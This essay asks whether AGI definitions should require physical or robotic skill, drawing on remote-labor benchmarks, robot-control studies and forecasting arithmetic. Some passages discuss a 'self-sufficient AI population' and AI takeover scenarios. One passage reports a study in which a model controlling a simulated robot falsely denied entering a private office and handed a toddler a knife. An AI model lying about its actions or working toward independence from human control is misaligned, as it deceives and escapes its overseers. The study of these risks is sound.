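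A site manager works mostly at a desk, drawing up schedules, ordering materials and negotiating with suppliers, but also has to walk around the site to spot problems such as a scaffold missing a brace. A definition that counts whole jobs excludes this one because of that walk, just as it excludes the accountant's because of the trip to the warehouse.

It is unclear whether the manager's walk around the site should count as physical work. The manager doesn't lift anything, and a drone could take the pictures. The manager knows where to look, which is a mental skill that few cognitive tests cover. An AI that is given photographs of the site doesn't need this skill, because someone has already decided what to photograph. Deciding where to look can be the hard part, as it was when the robot running Apple's HALO failed to turn and look for a box.

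### When the remote worker can control machines

A person can already do housework over the internet. The company experts who help 1X's home robot with difficult chores are remote workers in the ordinary sense, and their job is to handle objects in other people's homes.

A remote worker who may control machines can do physical work. Taken literally, a definition that requires an AI to do any job a person can do entirely through a computer already includes some housework. It will include more physical work as companies connect forklifts, diggers and kitchen robots to the internet. The coffee test would become remote work once a person could pass it from a distance. An AI could meet such a definition one year and fail it the next without getting any worse, because people had started doing more jobs remotely.

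Restricting the AI's equipment does not fully exclude physical work. Ng allows the AI a web browser, and a web page can show the view from a robot's camera and send commands to its arms, so a judge could test manual work without breaking the rules. A definition meant to exclude physical work has to do so explicitly, as Morris and colleagues do, or fix the list of remote jobs at a particular date.

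The question has become practical because general-purpose language models can now control robot arms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models made substantial progress on robotics evaluations. One of these is RoboDojo Sim, in which a model controls a pair of simulated arms. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on it and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Simulated arms never jam or wear out, so these scores probably overstate what the models could do with real ones. Still, both models were built mainly for work at a computer, and they could also control the arms through one.

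### How well AI does remote work

The broadest direct measurement of remote work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 real freelance projects. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers from the website Upwork, bought samples of their past work, and added some projects from elsewhere. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours.

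The AI gets the client's brief and the files that came with it. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark also compares AI with professionals, but its tasks are shorter and cover mainly office documents.

Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work such as local photography. They also excluded a good deal of purely remote work that was hard to test, such as tutoring, managing a team, and search-engine optimization, whose results take months to appear. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also excludes customer service, so the index can't show whether an AI would pass the Turing-AGI Test with Ng's own example, the call centre.

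The first results, in October 2025, were very low.

| Results published | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| | Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |

Manus, the best system in the first round, completed six of the 240 projects, mostly cheap ones that together made up about 1.2% of the total value. Mazeika and colleagues found that 46% of the AI systems' submissions were poor and 36% were incomplete. One video lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and simple interactive charts.

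GPT-5 scored 57% on *A Definition of AGI* and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index in the same month, although neither test includes physical work. Much of the gap arises because the first measures the mental abilities expected of a single educated adult, while the second requires finished professional work in 23 trades. No individual could do all of that work, so the index is closer to Aschenbrenner's definition, or to the remote part of OpenAI's, than to an ordinary idea of human-level intelligence.

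By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8%, but the testers had also improved the test conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second AI that criticized the work until it accepted the result or the money ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, up from a limit of $30 in the original set-up. Some of the improvement since October 2025 must have come from these changes. The later conditions are probably fairer, since an employer would also give a new designer the right software.

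The models' work on individual projects still had flaws. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone in place of an emerald-cut one. Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and the result would not have been acceptable. GPT-5.5 presented a picture from an image generator as a view of its 3D model of a bathroom, but the actual model was misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to catch this. An AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%.

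On the index, the models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, although METR's definition of AGI emphasizes projects that last for months. The models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving game.

In the November scores, which Hinchcliffe takes from Anthropic's announcement, Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the 240 projects, or about 99. That is more than sixteen times the best score of 13 months earlier. The pace can't continue for long, because one more doubling would bring the score to 83% and a second would exceed 100%. Even the best model still fails on most projects. GPT-6 Astra, which prompted the claims in September that AGI had arrived, completed about one in five, so it would not qualify as an AI that can do any remote job.

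It is somewhat unclear how well the index measures remote work in general. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page, and much of the benchmark is design and media work. But in other tests, too, AI does a large part of professional computer work but not all of it. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9%.

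Epoch tried something closer to Aschenbrenner's test by giving AI models its own employees' work. Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when marked by the standards Epoch applies to people. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including those two newer ones, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

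### Were the definitions narrowed to suit AI?

Critics can object that these definitions leave out physical work because AI is bad at it. Mitchell's history supports this objection, since she traces the narrower usage to robots' continued trouble handling objects. *Levels of AGI* also supports it by listing the lag in physical capabilities among the reasons for excluding them. Several of these definitions also come from people at companies that sell software, and those companies would benefit from a definition that software alone could meet.

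The timing counts against the strongest version of this charge. Legg and Goertzel were already using "AGI" for cognitive tasks in 2001, when AI could do very little office work, so they can't have been fitting the term to language models. The newer definitions aren't especially easy for current AI to meet, either. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 10% of the score to storing new memories, where GPT-5 scored zero, and Ng designed a test partly in the hope of showing that companies had claimed too much.

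Defenders also argue that excluding physical tasks separates intelligence from machinery. A surgeon who loses the use of both hands can no longer operate, but is no less intelligent. Likewise, if no robot hand can hold the smallest screw in the model Ferrari, the build will fail however intelligent the AI controlling the hand is.

This is a good argument for leaving out strength, grip and battery life, but a weaker one for leaving out motor skill, which Hendrycks and colleagues also exclude. Even a robot with a good hand needs software to work out how to guide a flexible lead behind a flange without bending it. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra both controlled simulated arms in RoboDojo Sim, and one scored more than twice as high as the other. The arms had no physical motors, so better motors can't explain the difference. A test that gave every AI the same robot would remove most differences in machinery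 and still measure control, which none of the cognitive-only definitions measures.

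## Whether general intelligence should be tested with a body

People who want AGI to pass a test with a robot have different reasons. Some believe that intelligence can't develop without a body. Some regard skill with objects as a large part of intelligence. Others care mainly about whether AI could manage without people doing physical work for it.

### Can a mind develop without a body?

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) that at least some symbols must get their meaning through the senses. He gave the example of someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Brooks argued the same year, in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, that researchers should build intelligence up from machines that sense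 and act in the real world, instead of starting with abstract reasoning.

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, applied this line of thought to language models. They argued that a sentence is one interpretation of a situation and leaves most of it out. "Pork belly can be eaten" is true only if somebody has cooked it and the diner has no allergy or religious objection, and a list of every such exception would be too long to use. They also argued that planning depends on the body that will carry out the plan. A route through a building may suit a child-sized robot but not a truck-sized robot, which might hit the ceiling or be too heavy for the floor.

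These are claims about how intelligence develops, so they give little support to a physical test. If an AI can't become intelligent without a body, any AI that passes a demanding set of mental tests must have had one, so examiners don't need to check. An AI that passed those tests without ever having had a body would show that the claim is wrong. Tan and Jaiswal also define embodiment to include acting in a virtual environment, so a system could meet their condition in a simulator without ever touching a real object.

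They also argue, separately, that only physical tests would convince people. They predicted that most discerning AI researchers would not fully accept a claim of AGI until the system had controlled a robot in uncontrolled, real-world conditions for an extended period. The claims about GPT-6 Astra partly tested this prediction. Huang and Brockman were willing to announce AGI without any robot, and many researchers were unconvinced. But Walsh doubted Astra's cognitive abilities and the AGI Society asked for a definition, so their objections were not about the lack of a robot.

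### Skills that people overlook

Tan and Jaiswal anticipated the objection that controlling a robot is robotics and has nothing to do with AGI. They replied that, by the same reasoning, one could also exclude vision and language from AGI, until only abstract reasoning remained. In their view, decades of research on abstract reasoning had shown how much this oversimplifies the problem.

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution has made these skills so automatic that people don't notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is recent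 and feels like hard work. A definition of general intelligence based on what people find difficult would therefore leave out much of what the brain does.

Zador, Escola and colleagues based a test on this idea in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Through NeuroAI* (2023). In their "embodied Turing test", an artificial animal has to interact with its surroundings as skilfully as the real one. A judge might check whether an artificial beaver can build a dam or an artificial squirrel can jump through trees. The test requires no language, and researchers could start with simple animals and work up to people.

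Moravec's paradox shows that physical skill is hard to engineer, but being hard to engineer doesn't make a skill part of intelligence. The immune system is also ancient, complicated and beyond anyone's ability to build, and nobody counts it towards a person's intelligence. Squirrels jump between branches better than any human, but that skill doesn't make them more intelligent.

Some physical skills are closer to knowledge than to reflexes. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on a simulated contest in which general-purpose AI models controlled robots. In one trial, the model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it so awkwardly that the lift failed. After testers added a hint to use the handles, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both arms. The arms were the same both times, so the model had lacked knowledge that every cook has. It seems reasonable to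 count such knowledge as intelligence, though the case for counting balance and reflexes is weaker. A written exam could easily have missed that the model lacked it.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use Moravec's paradox to argue that human abilities are specialized and only seem general because people can't perceive their own blind spots. In their account, people find walking easy because their ancestors needed it to survive, and find chess hard because their ancestors didn't need it. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with the best computers.

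Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The researchers would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can *learn* to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also fill gaps where people have no ability. Physical tests would still matter under this definition because nursing and building are surely important. The researchers also criticize Hassabis's phrase "cognitive task", partly because it seems to exclude skills such as locomotion.

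The tests would have to change, because Goldfeder and colleagues want to judge a system by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. Testing whether a robot can make coffee after practising in a thousand kitchens would show little about that. A better test would give the robot a chore it had never seen and time how long it took to outdo a person. They also expect specialized systems to beat general ones, which suggests that an excellent surgical robot shouldn't lose marks for being unable to assemble a model Ferrari.

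Defining general intelligence by "important" tasks raises the same problem as defining it by "economically valuable" ones. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition because evaluators would have to test an ever-growing set of tasks. But the set of important tasks also grows, and someone would have to decide whether it includes folding laundry.

### AI that could do without people

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is less concerned with what counts as intelligence than with whether AI could take over the world. In January 2026, she proposed a milestone called a "self-sufficient AI population" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Such a population consists of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, and it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

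To avoid shutting down, the AIs would have to use robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Eventually, as materials and energy sources ran short, they would need new science to find others.

Cotra prefers a self-sufficient AI population as the milestone because people interpret phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in very different ways, whereas most can picture a world of machines continuing without humans. The milestone also bears directly on extinction risk, since AIs that killed everyone before they could run their own power stations would not survive either. She thought such a population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

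In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He expects the step from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or more robots that are cheap and easy to repair to take 10 to 20 years. Six years earlier, he had written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere, and they still haven't.

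Lee also doubts that AIs would have all the unwritten knowledge they needed. He thinks that if every semiconductor worker disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because it is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

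Self-sufficiency is a poor basis for a definition of AGI because it depends on a whole economy. The same AI would pass or fail according to how many robots and mines people had connected to it. Cotra accepts this. She expects the AI industry to automate itself within a couple of years of being able to. She didn't propose self-sufficiency as a definition of AGI, a term she tries to avoid.

Lee also thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. For example, an AI could make all the decisions and direct people who wear cameras and earpieces. She thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people. Anyone worried about AI takeover therefore has good reason to track physical ability separately, since a single date for AGI would hide whether AI still needs people for physical work.

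Nobody can run Cotra's test directly, because it would require every human to die. She proposes instead estimating how many people the current AI population depends on, then tracking that number as it falls. She guesses that it is now in the tens of millions.

### Bad bodies or bad brains?

Today's humanoid robots are not very useful, and Cotra and Lee disagree about why. Cotra leans towards blaming their "brains". Lee points to the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, adds Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot properly.

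A physical test is unfair to an AI that fails because of its body, just as it would be to a person paralysed by an injury. The comparison isn't exact, because the injury stops the brain's commands from reaching the muscles, while an AI without a body may also lack the skill to control one.

Someone paralysed from birth may never have learned to control a hand and is no less intelligent, so motor skill can't be necessary for intelligence. Sight isn't necessary either, since blind people are intelligent too. But Hendrycks and colleagues give visual processing 10% of their AGI score and require a full score, so an AI that couldn't see would not be AGI. If a definition of *general* intelligence can require sight, it can require motor skill too.

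Teleoperation can help show whether a robot fails a task because of its body or because of how it is controlled. If a remote operator can do the task with the robot, its body is good enough for that task, so an AI that fails with the same robot must be worse at controlling it than the operator.

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared human and AI control of the same robot arm as it moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The arm took an average of 10.5 seconds per item when a person controlled it. With the two best of four AI models, it took about 77 seconds, counting a time penalty for failures, even though the models had trained on 13 hours of demonstrations of this task. Better control alone could therefore make the arm about seven times as fast. The body probably matters too. The paper also mentions a "human pace" of about 2.7 seconds per item, and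 if that means a person working by hand, the arm and its controls slow people down by a factor of four.

An AI can nearly match a human operator on a short task it has practised. In *Teleopit* (2026), a person controlling a humanoid robot got a bottle into a box in 96 of 100 attempts. Two AI models trained on the successful attempts did so in 18 and 19 of 20 attempts. Finer control is harder to learn. Anthropic found that people could, with practice, steer a robot dog so that it gently nudged a beach ball back to where it had started. Its Claude model got the same robot into position behind the ball but then knocked the ball about with little control.

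When a person operates a robot, failure is harder to interpret than success. In the experiments in *SAPS* (2026), thirteen people operated a real robot and succeeded more often when they shared control with an AI model than when they worked alone. The robot's body could evidently do more than people achieved with it by themselves. If a person and an AI both fail at a task, the robot's hands may be inadequate, but the person may also have had awkward controls or a poor view.

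A limited body can also lead to poor control. In one experiment in *The Missing Touch* (2026), people used a robot to roll a peg, with or without equipment that let them feel what the robot was touching. The researchers then trained one AI model on each set of demonstrations. The model trained on demonstrations from people who could feel the robot's contact needed 13 attempts to succeed 12 times, and the other needed 19. The samples are small, but the results fit Brooks's argument that missing sensors lead to worse training data.

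Robot hands may be better than Lee supposes. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) presents a system that gives operators human-level skill at moving objects within a robot's hand. If that holds for a wide range of tasks, the main obstacle in those tasks is controlling the hand. Lee's concerns about cost and repairs would remain.

### General-purpose models at the controls

Until recently, progress in language models did little for robots. Andon Labs' *LLM robots can't pass butter* describes an experiment from late 2025 in which language models ran an office robot and showed "very little practical intelligence". In July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave several models a variety of robots to control in *Claude plays robotics*. On a set of 40 tasks with a simulated arm, no model completed more than 5.5%.

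GPT-6 Astra did much better that September. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that people wondered how the model would do with robots because it was good at 3D modelling. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and by the fifth try it had painted the bridge very well.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra more systematically, on all 42 tasks in the RoboDojo simulator. At each turn, Astra received camera images and the current positions of two robot arms, and chose where each gripper should go next. Ordinary software then converted those choices into joint movements, without using a robot-trained model. Across 2,100 trials, Astra had a higher average success rate than any of the 40 specialized robot models on the public leaderboard, the best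 of which was DM0.5.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coping with varied conditions | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| **Average** | **22.5%** | **19.3%** |

Astra leads only because of the open-ended tasks. Without them, DM0.5 would be ahead by 23.7% to 20.4%. On a task that involved solving an equation, Astra succeeded in 40% of trials and the specialized models in none. But it poured liquid into a cup successfully in only 4% of trials, compared with 42% for the best specialized model. Astra also had the advantage of a written description of each task and its stages, which the specialized models did not receive.

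The older GPT-5.5 controlled the same simulated arms through the same software and averaged 0.9%, so the difference came from the model. This counts against the view that understanding the physical world has to begin with a body, unless OpenAI trained Astra on a lot of robot data. It counts equally against the view that robotics has nothing to do with general intelligence. Astra's 4% on precision tasks shows that control doesn't follow automatically from general ability, so a physical test wouldn't be redundant.

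*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues stopped testing Astra on real robot arms after 33 recorded trials because it repeatedly commanded unsafe movements that damaged the equipment. Leet and colleagues then tested nine general-purpose models on a real two-armed robot, with software to block sudden large movements. The six tasks included stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. The best models averaged 45% to 48%, with partial credit and a limit of 40 actions per trial. The top score had doubled about every 54 days between July and October.

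Much of the difference between strong and weak models was in how they diagnosed problems. The bowls had such thin walls that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or nothing. The stronger models lifted the gripper to check, while the weaker ones often wasted actions trying to pick up bowls they were already holding. On the hardest task, standing two bottles upright, the models got even one bottle up in only 6 of 180 trials. The arms had to stretch almost to their full length to reach the bottles. A person at the controls could show whether the task was possible.

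Newer models have improved further. In late November, general-purpose language models ranked first and second in the Robot Intelligence Index, ahead of every model built for robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground, which sells robot evaluations, also said that most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows that language models' skill at controlling a robot still varies widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra controlled a simulated humanoid and succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, including every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano. All the models could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

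The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports that Astra followed 92% of navigation instructions successfully but struggled to coordinate a robot's fingers around an object. *VICTR* (2026) also finds Astra a capable planner but argues that models trained for a specific robot are still better at carrying out the movements. Combining the two kinds of model may work better than using either alone.

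### What a written test can miss

A model can also give the right answer in text and fail to act on it. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a December study from Anthropic's fellows programme, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when the situations were described in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much less safely. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, despite knowing or suspecting that it had.

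A model might hand over a knife because it misread the scene, but misreading can't explain why a model that knew or suspected the truth would deny it. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict what would happen in an ordinary home. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests, supports the general finding. It presents each task in six settings, from chat to robot control, with the same information about the danger, and it also found that safe behaviour in chat did not predict safe behaviour in robot control.

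The Claude models' failures involved perception, judgement and honesty, which even a cognitive-only definition of AGI ought to cover, and these failures had not appeared in the written versions of the same situations. An examiner could therefore have good reason to test an AI by putting it in charge of a robot, even if physical skill does not count towards meeting the definition.

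## How a physical requirement changes a forecast date

Adding a physical requirement to a definition of AGI can only make its forecast date later or leave it unchanged. How much later depends on how hard the cognitive and physical parts are, and on whether progress in one tends to accompany progress in the other. Real forecasts also differ in how the question was worded and who answered it, so invented numbers show the effect more clearly.

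### The later of two dates

If a definition of AGI includes both cognitive and physical criteria, AGI arrives when the later of the two sets is met. If software meets the cognitive criteria in 2029 and a robot meets the physical ones in 2035, AGI arrives in 2035. The chance of AGI by any given year is therefore the chance that both sets of criteria have been met by then.

The table starts with one forecaster's invented probabilities for the cognitive and physical criteria. The last three columns show the probability that both criteria are met, under different assumptions about how they are related.

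| By the start of | Cognitive | Physical | Both, if tied together | Both, if independent | Both, if opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10.0% | 0% |
| 2030 | 65% | 35% | 35% | 22.8% | 0% |
| 2032 | 75% | 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 2034 | 82% | 62% | 62% | 50.8% | 44% |
| 2036 | 87% | 72% | 72% | 62.6% | 59% |
| **Median** | **2028** | **2032** | **2032** | **late 2033** | **late 2034** |

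The medians of late 2033 and late 2034 assume that probability rises steadily between the dates shown. The physical requirement makes the median four to seven years later than the cognitive median of 2028, even though the forecaster's views on software and robots don't change.

C is the chance that AI has met the cognitive criteria by a given date, and P is the chance that it has met the physical criteria by then.

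If the two sets of criteria are **independent**, learning that one has been met doesn't change the probability that the other has, so the probability that both have been met is C × P. For 2032, this is 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375.

The probability that AI has met both sets of criteria is at most min(C, P), the smaller of the two probabilities. It equals min(C, P) if AI always meets the easier criteria by the time it meets the harder ones. In this example the physical criteria are harder in every year, so the forecast for AGI is the same as the forecast for robots.

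If the cognitive and physical criteria are **opposed**, meaning that their failures overlap as little as possible, the chance of AGI is max(0, C + P − 1), where C and P are the chances that each set is met. By 2032 there is a 25% chance that the cognitive criteria are still unmet and a 50% chance that the physical ones are. If those failures never coincide, there is a 75% chance that at least one set is unmet, which leaves a 25% chance of AGI. In 2028 the two chances of failure add up to 130%, so they can cover every possibility and the chance of AGI can be zero.

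These limits hold whatever the relationship between software and robots, so they are a useful check on a forecaster. To be consistent, anyone who gives one part a 75% chance and the other 50% has to give the two together between 25% and 50%. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies the same rule to AI systems that make predictions.

### When the physical task is the easy part

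A physical requirement can also make almost no difference. Suppose a definition demands expert performance in every remote job, including projects that last for months, but its only physical task is to make one cup of coffee in one unfamiliar kitchen. A forecaster might give these probabilities:

| By the start of | Cognitive | Physical | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 30% | 85% | 25.5% |
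| 2040 | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| 2045 | 65% | 98% | 63.7% |

The median forecast date for the cognitive requirement alone is 2040, and also requiring a robot to make coffee delays it by only about nine months. The delay is small because a robot will almost certainly have made coffee by the time software can do every remote job. If the dates for the two requirements are perfectly correlated, the median doesn't move, and even if they are perfectly negatively correlated, it moves by less than a year and a half.

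If the software and robotics parts have similar median dates, AGI is likely to come later than either. Two independent events that each have a 50% chance by 2035 have only a 25% chance of both happening by then. Project planners call this merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US government's audit office (GAO), gives an example in which two tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, but the milestone that needs both has only a 36% chance. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* finds that planners' estimates are least accurate when parallel paths have similar average lengths and a wide range of possible outcomes. Forecasts for software and robots often have a very wide range, so a forecaster with similar medians for the two should be wary of giving the same median for AGI.

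### AI that speeds up robotics

The dates at which AI succeeds with software and with robots are probably not independent, though assuming they are makes the arithmetic easier. If AI can do the work of a robotics engineer, early success with software makes early success with robots more likely.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that an AI that can do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require real-time control, spatial reasoning and physical prediction. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines have long been able to do skilled work when controlled well. If Binder is right, and a definition's cognitive requirement is as demanding as "every remote job", AI should meet the physical requirement soon after the cognitive one.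 The argument is weaker for a lower cognitive requirement, such as passing exams, which doesn't involve real-time control.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) provides some direct evidence that AI speeds up robotics research. Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog without human help, finishing four tasks, including connecting to the dog's sensors, in under 10 minutes. A team of people with an older Claude model had taken about three hours, and a team without AI about six. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, which suggests that general progress in AI carries over to robotics. But none of the four tasks involved low-level motor control or gently nudging a ball, a task Claude had failed at.

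Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, gave coding agents real robot arms and let them run the research themselves. The agents read papers, rewrote the training code, tested it on the arms and tried again. They reached 99% success on tasks such as putting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie. Using eight robots instead of one cut the time needed for the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

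That 99% is less impressive because the robot had up to eight attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 44% chance of success on each would be enough to reach 99%. People also had to help the agents set up each task so that the robot could reset the scene and recognize success. All three agents solved a block-pushing task in simulation, but two of them failed at it on real arms. AI can evidently take over much of the trial and error in robotics, but these were narrow tasks that people had prepared.

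A forecaster can include this link by multiplying C by the chance of physical success *given* cognitive success. In the first example, suppose the chance that robots are ready by 2032 rises from 50% to 60% if AI has met the cognitive criteria by then. The chance of both is then 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%, instead of 37.5%. To keep the overall chance that robots are ready at 50%, the forecaster must also give them only a 20% chance of being ready if the cognitive criteria are unmet.

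A forecaster who becomes more convinced that AI will speed up robotics should usually also raise the figures in the physical column. If they change only the link between the columns, the median for AGI can't be earlier than 2032, because the median for robots is still 2032.

The gap between the two dates could also widen. Companies have limited money, chips and researchers, so prioritizing office automation could leave less for robotics. This would probably slow robotics less than AI speeds it up, since general-purpose models built mainly for computer work have also become much better at controlling robots. If so, the median in the first example would fall between 2032 and late 2033.

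Cognitive and physical work can be automated decades apart even when the same growth in computing power drives both. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an illustrative calculation in which physical work needs far more computing power than cognitive work. Cognitive work is automated after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The example depends on an assumed computing requirement for physical tasks, so it isn't a forecast.

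Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) also expects physical tasks to come later, though for more practical reasons. Physical tasks are more varied, data about them is expensive to collect, and software avoids many real-world complications. These are reasons to expect a gap, but they don't establish how long it would be.

### How the wording changes the delay

**One task or all of them.** The first example could require three physical tasks, each with the probabilities in the physical column, instead of a single set of physical criteria. If all the tasks are independent, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 63% to 32%, and the median moves beyond 2036. If one breakthrough would solve all three, the forecast doesn't change. Real tasks fall between these two cases, because a better robot hand helps with both cooking and plumbing, but the robot still has to learn each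 skill.

Small risks add up over a long list of tasks, as they do over the steps of assembling the model car. The forecast date for a definition that requires "every physical task a human can do" therefore depends on the task that is hardest to automate.

Requiring a robot to succeed reliably, rather than once, tends to make a forecast both later and less certain. A robot that fails half the time can pass a test that needs one demonstration. If engineers halve its failure rate every year, it will take nearly six years to reach 99% reliability and almost seven more to reach 99.99%. Progress may not be that steady. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years before, and that it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

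**Ability or deployment.** If a definition also requires robots to be in wide use, the time needed to build and install them is added to the later date. A fixed three-year lag would move the independent median in the first example from late 2033 to late 2036. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that survey forecasts for "full automation of labor" cover economic deployment as well as capability. This may be one reason they are decades later than forecasts for machines that can do every task.

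The lag depends heavily on how fast robot production can grow. According to Forethought, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, but could double in about a year if AI provided abundant cognitive labour. A hundredfold increase would take 40 years at the first rate and less than seven at the second. Binder expects production to grow from near zero to tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI, partly because robots would be so profitable. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. Lee estimates 10 to 20 years for mass production, partly because he expects early robots to break down often.

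Deployment may also be faster if the necessary abilities arrive late. Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that if they take several more years, the AI industry will by then have automated much of its work with earlier systems and can quickly switch to new ones. If so, a forecaster should add a shorter lag to a late date than to an early one.

Some rules, such as those for Metaculus's general AI question, accept a credible statement in place of a demonstration. This makes the expected date earlier even if robots are no better, because a company can satisfy the physical requirement in either way. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a demonstration by 2032 and, independently, a 20% chance that judges have accepted a statement by then. The chance of at least one is 60%. If the physical requirement is independent of the others, this raises the forecast for AGI by 2032 from 37.5% to 45%.

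### Why subtracting medians misleads

Subtracting the median date for AGI without a physical requirement from the median date with one shows how far the requirement moves the median. This difference doesn't necessarily equal the median delay between the day software meets the cognitive criteria and the day robots meet the physical requirement.

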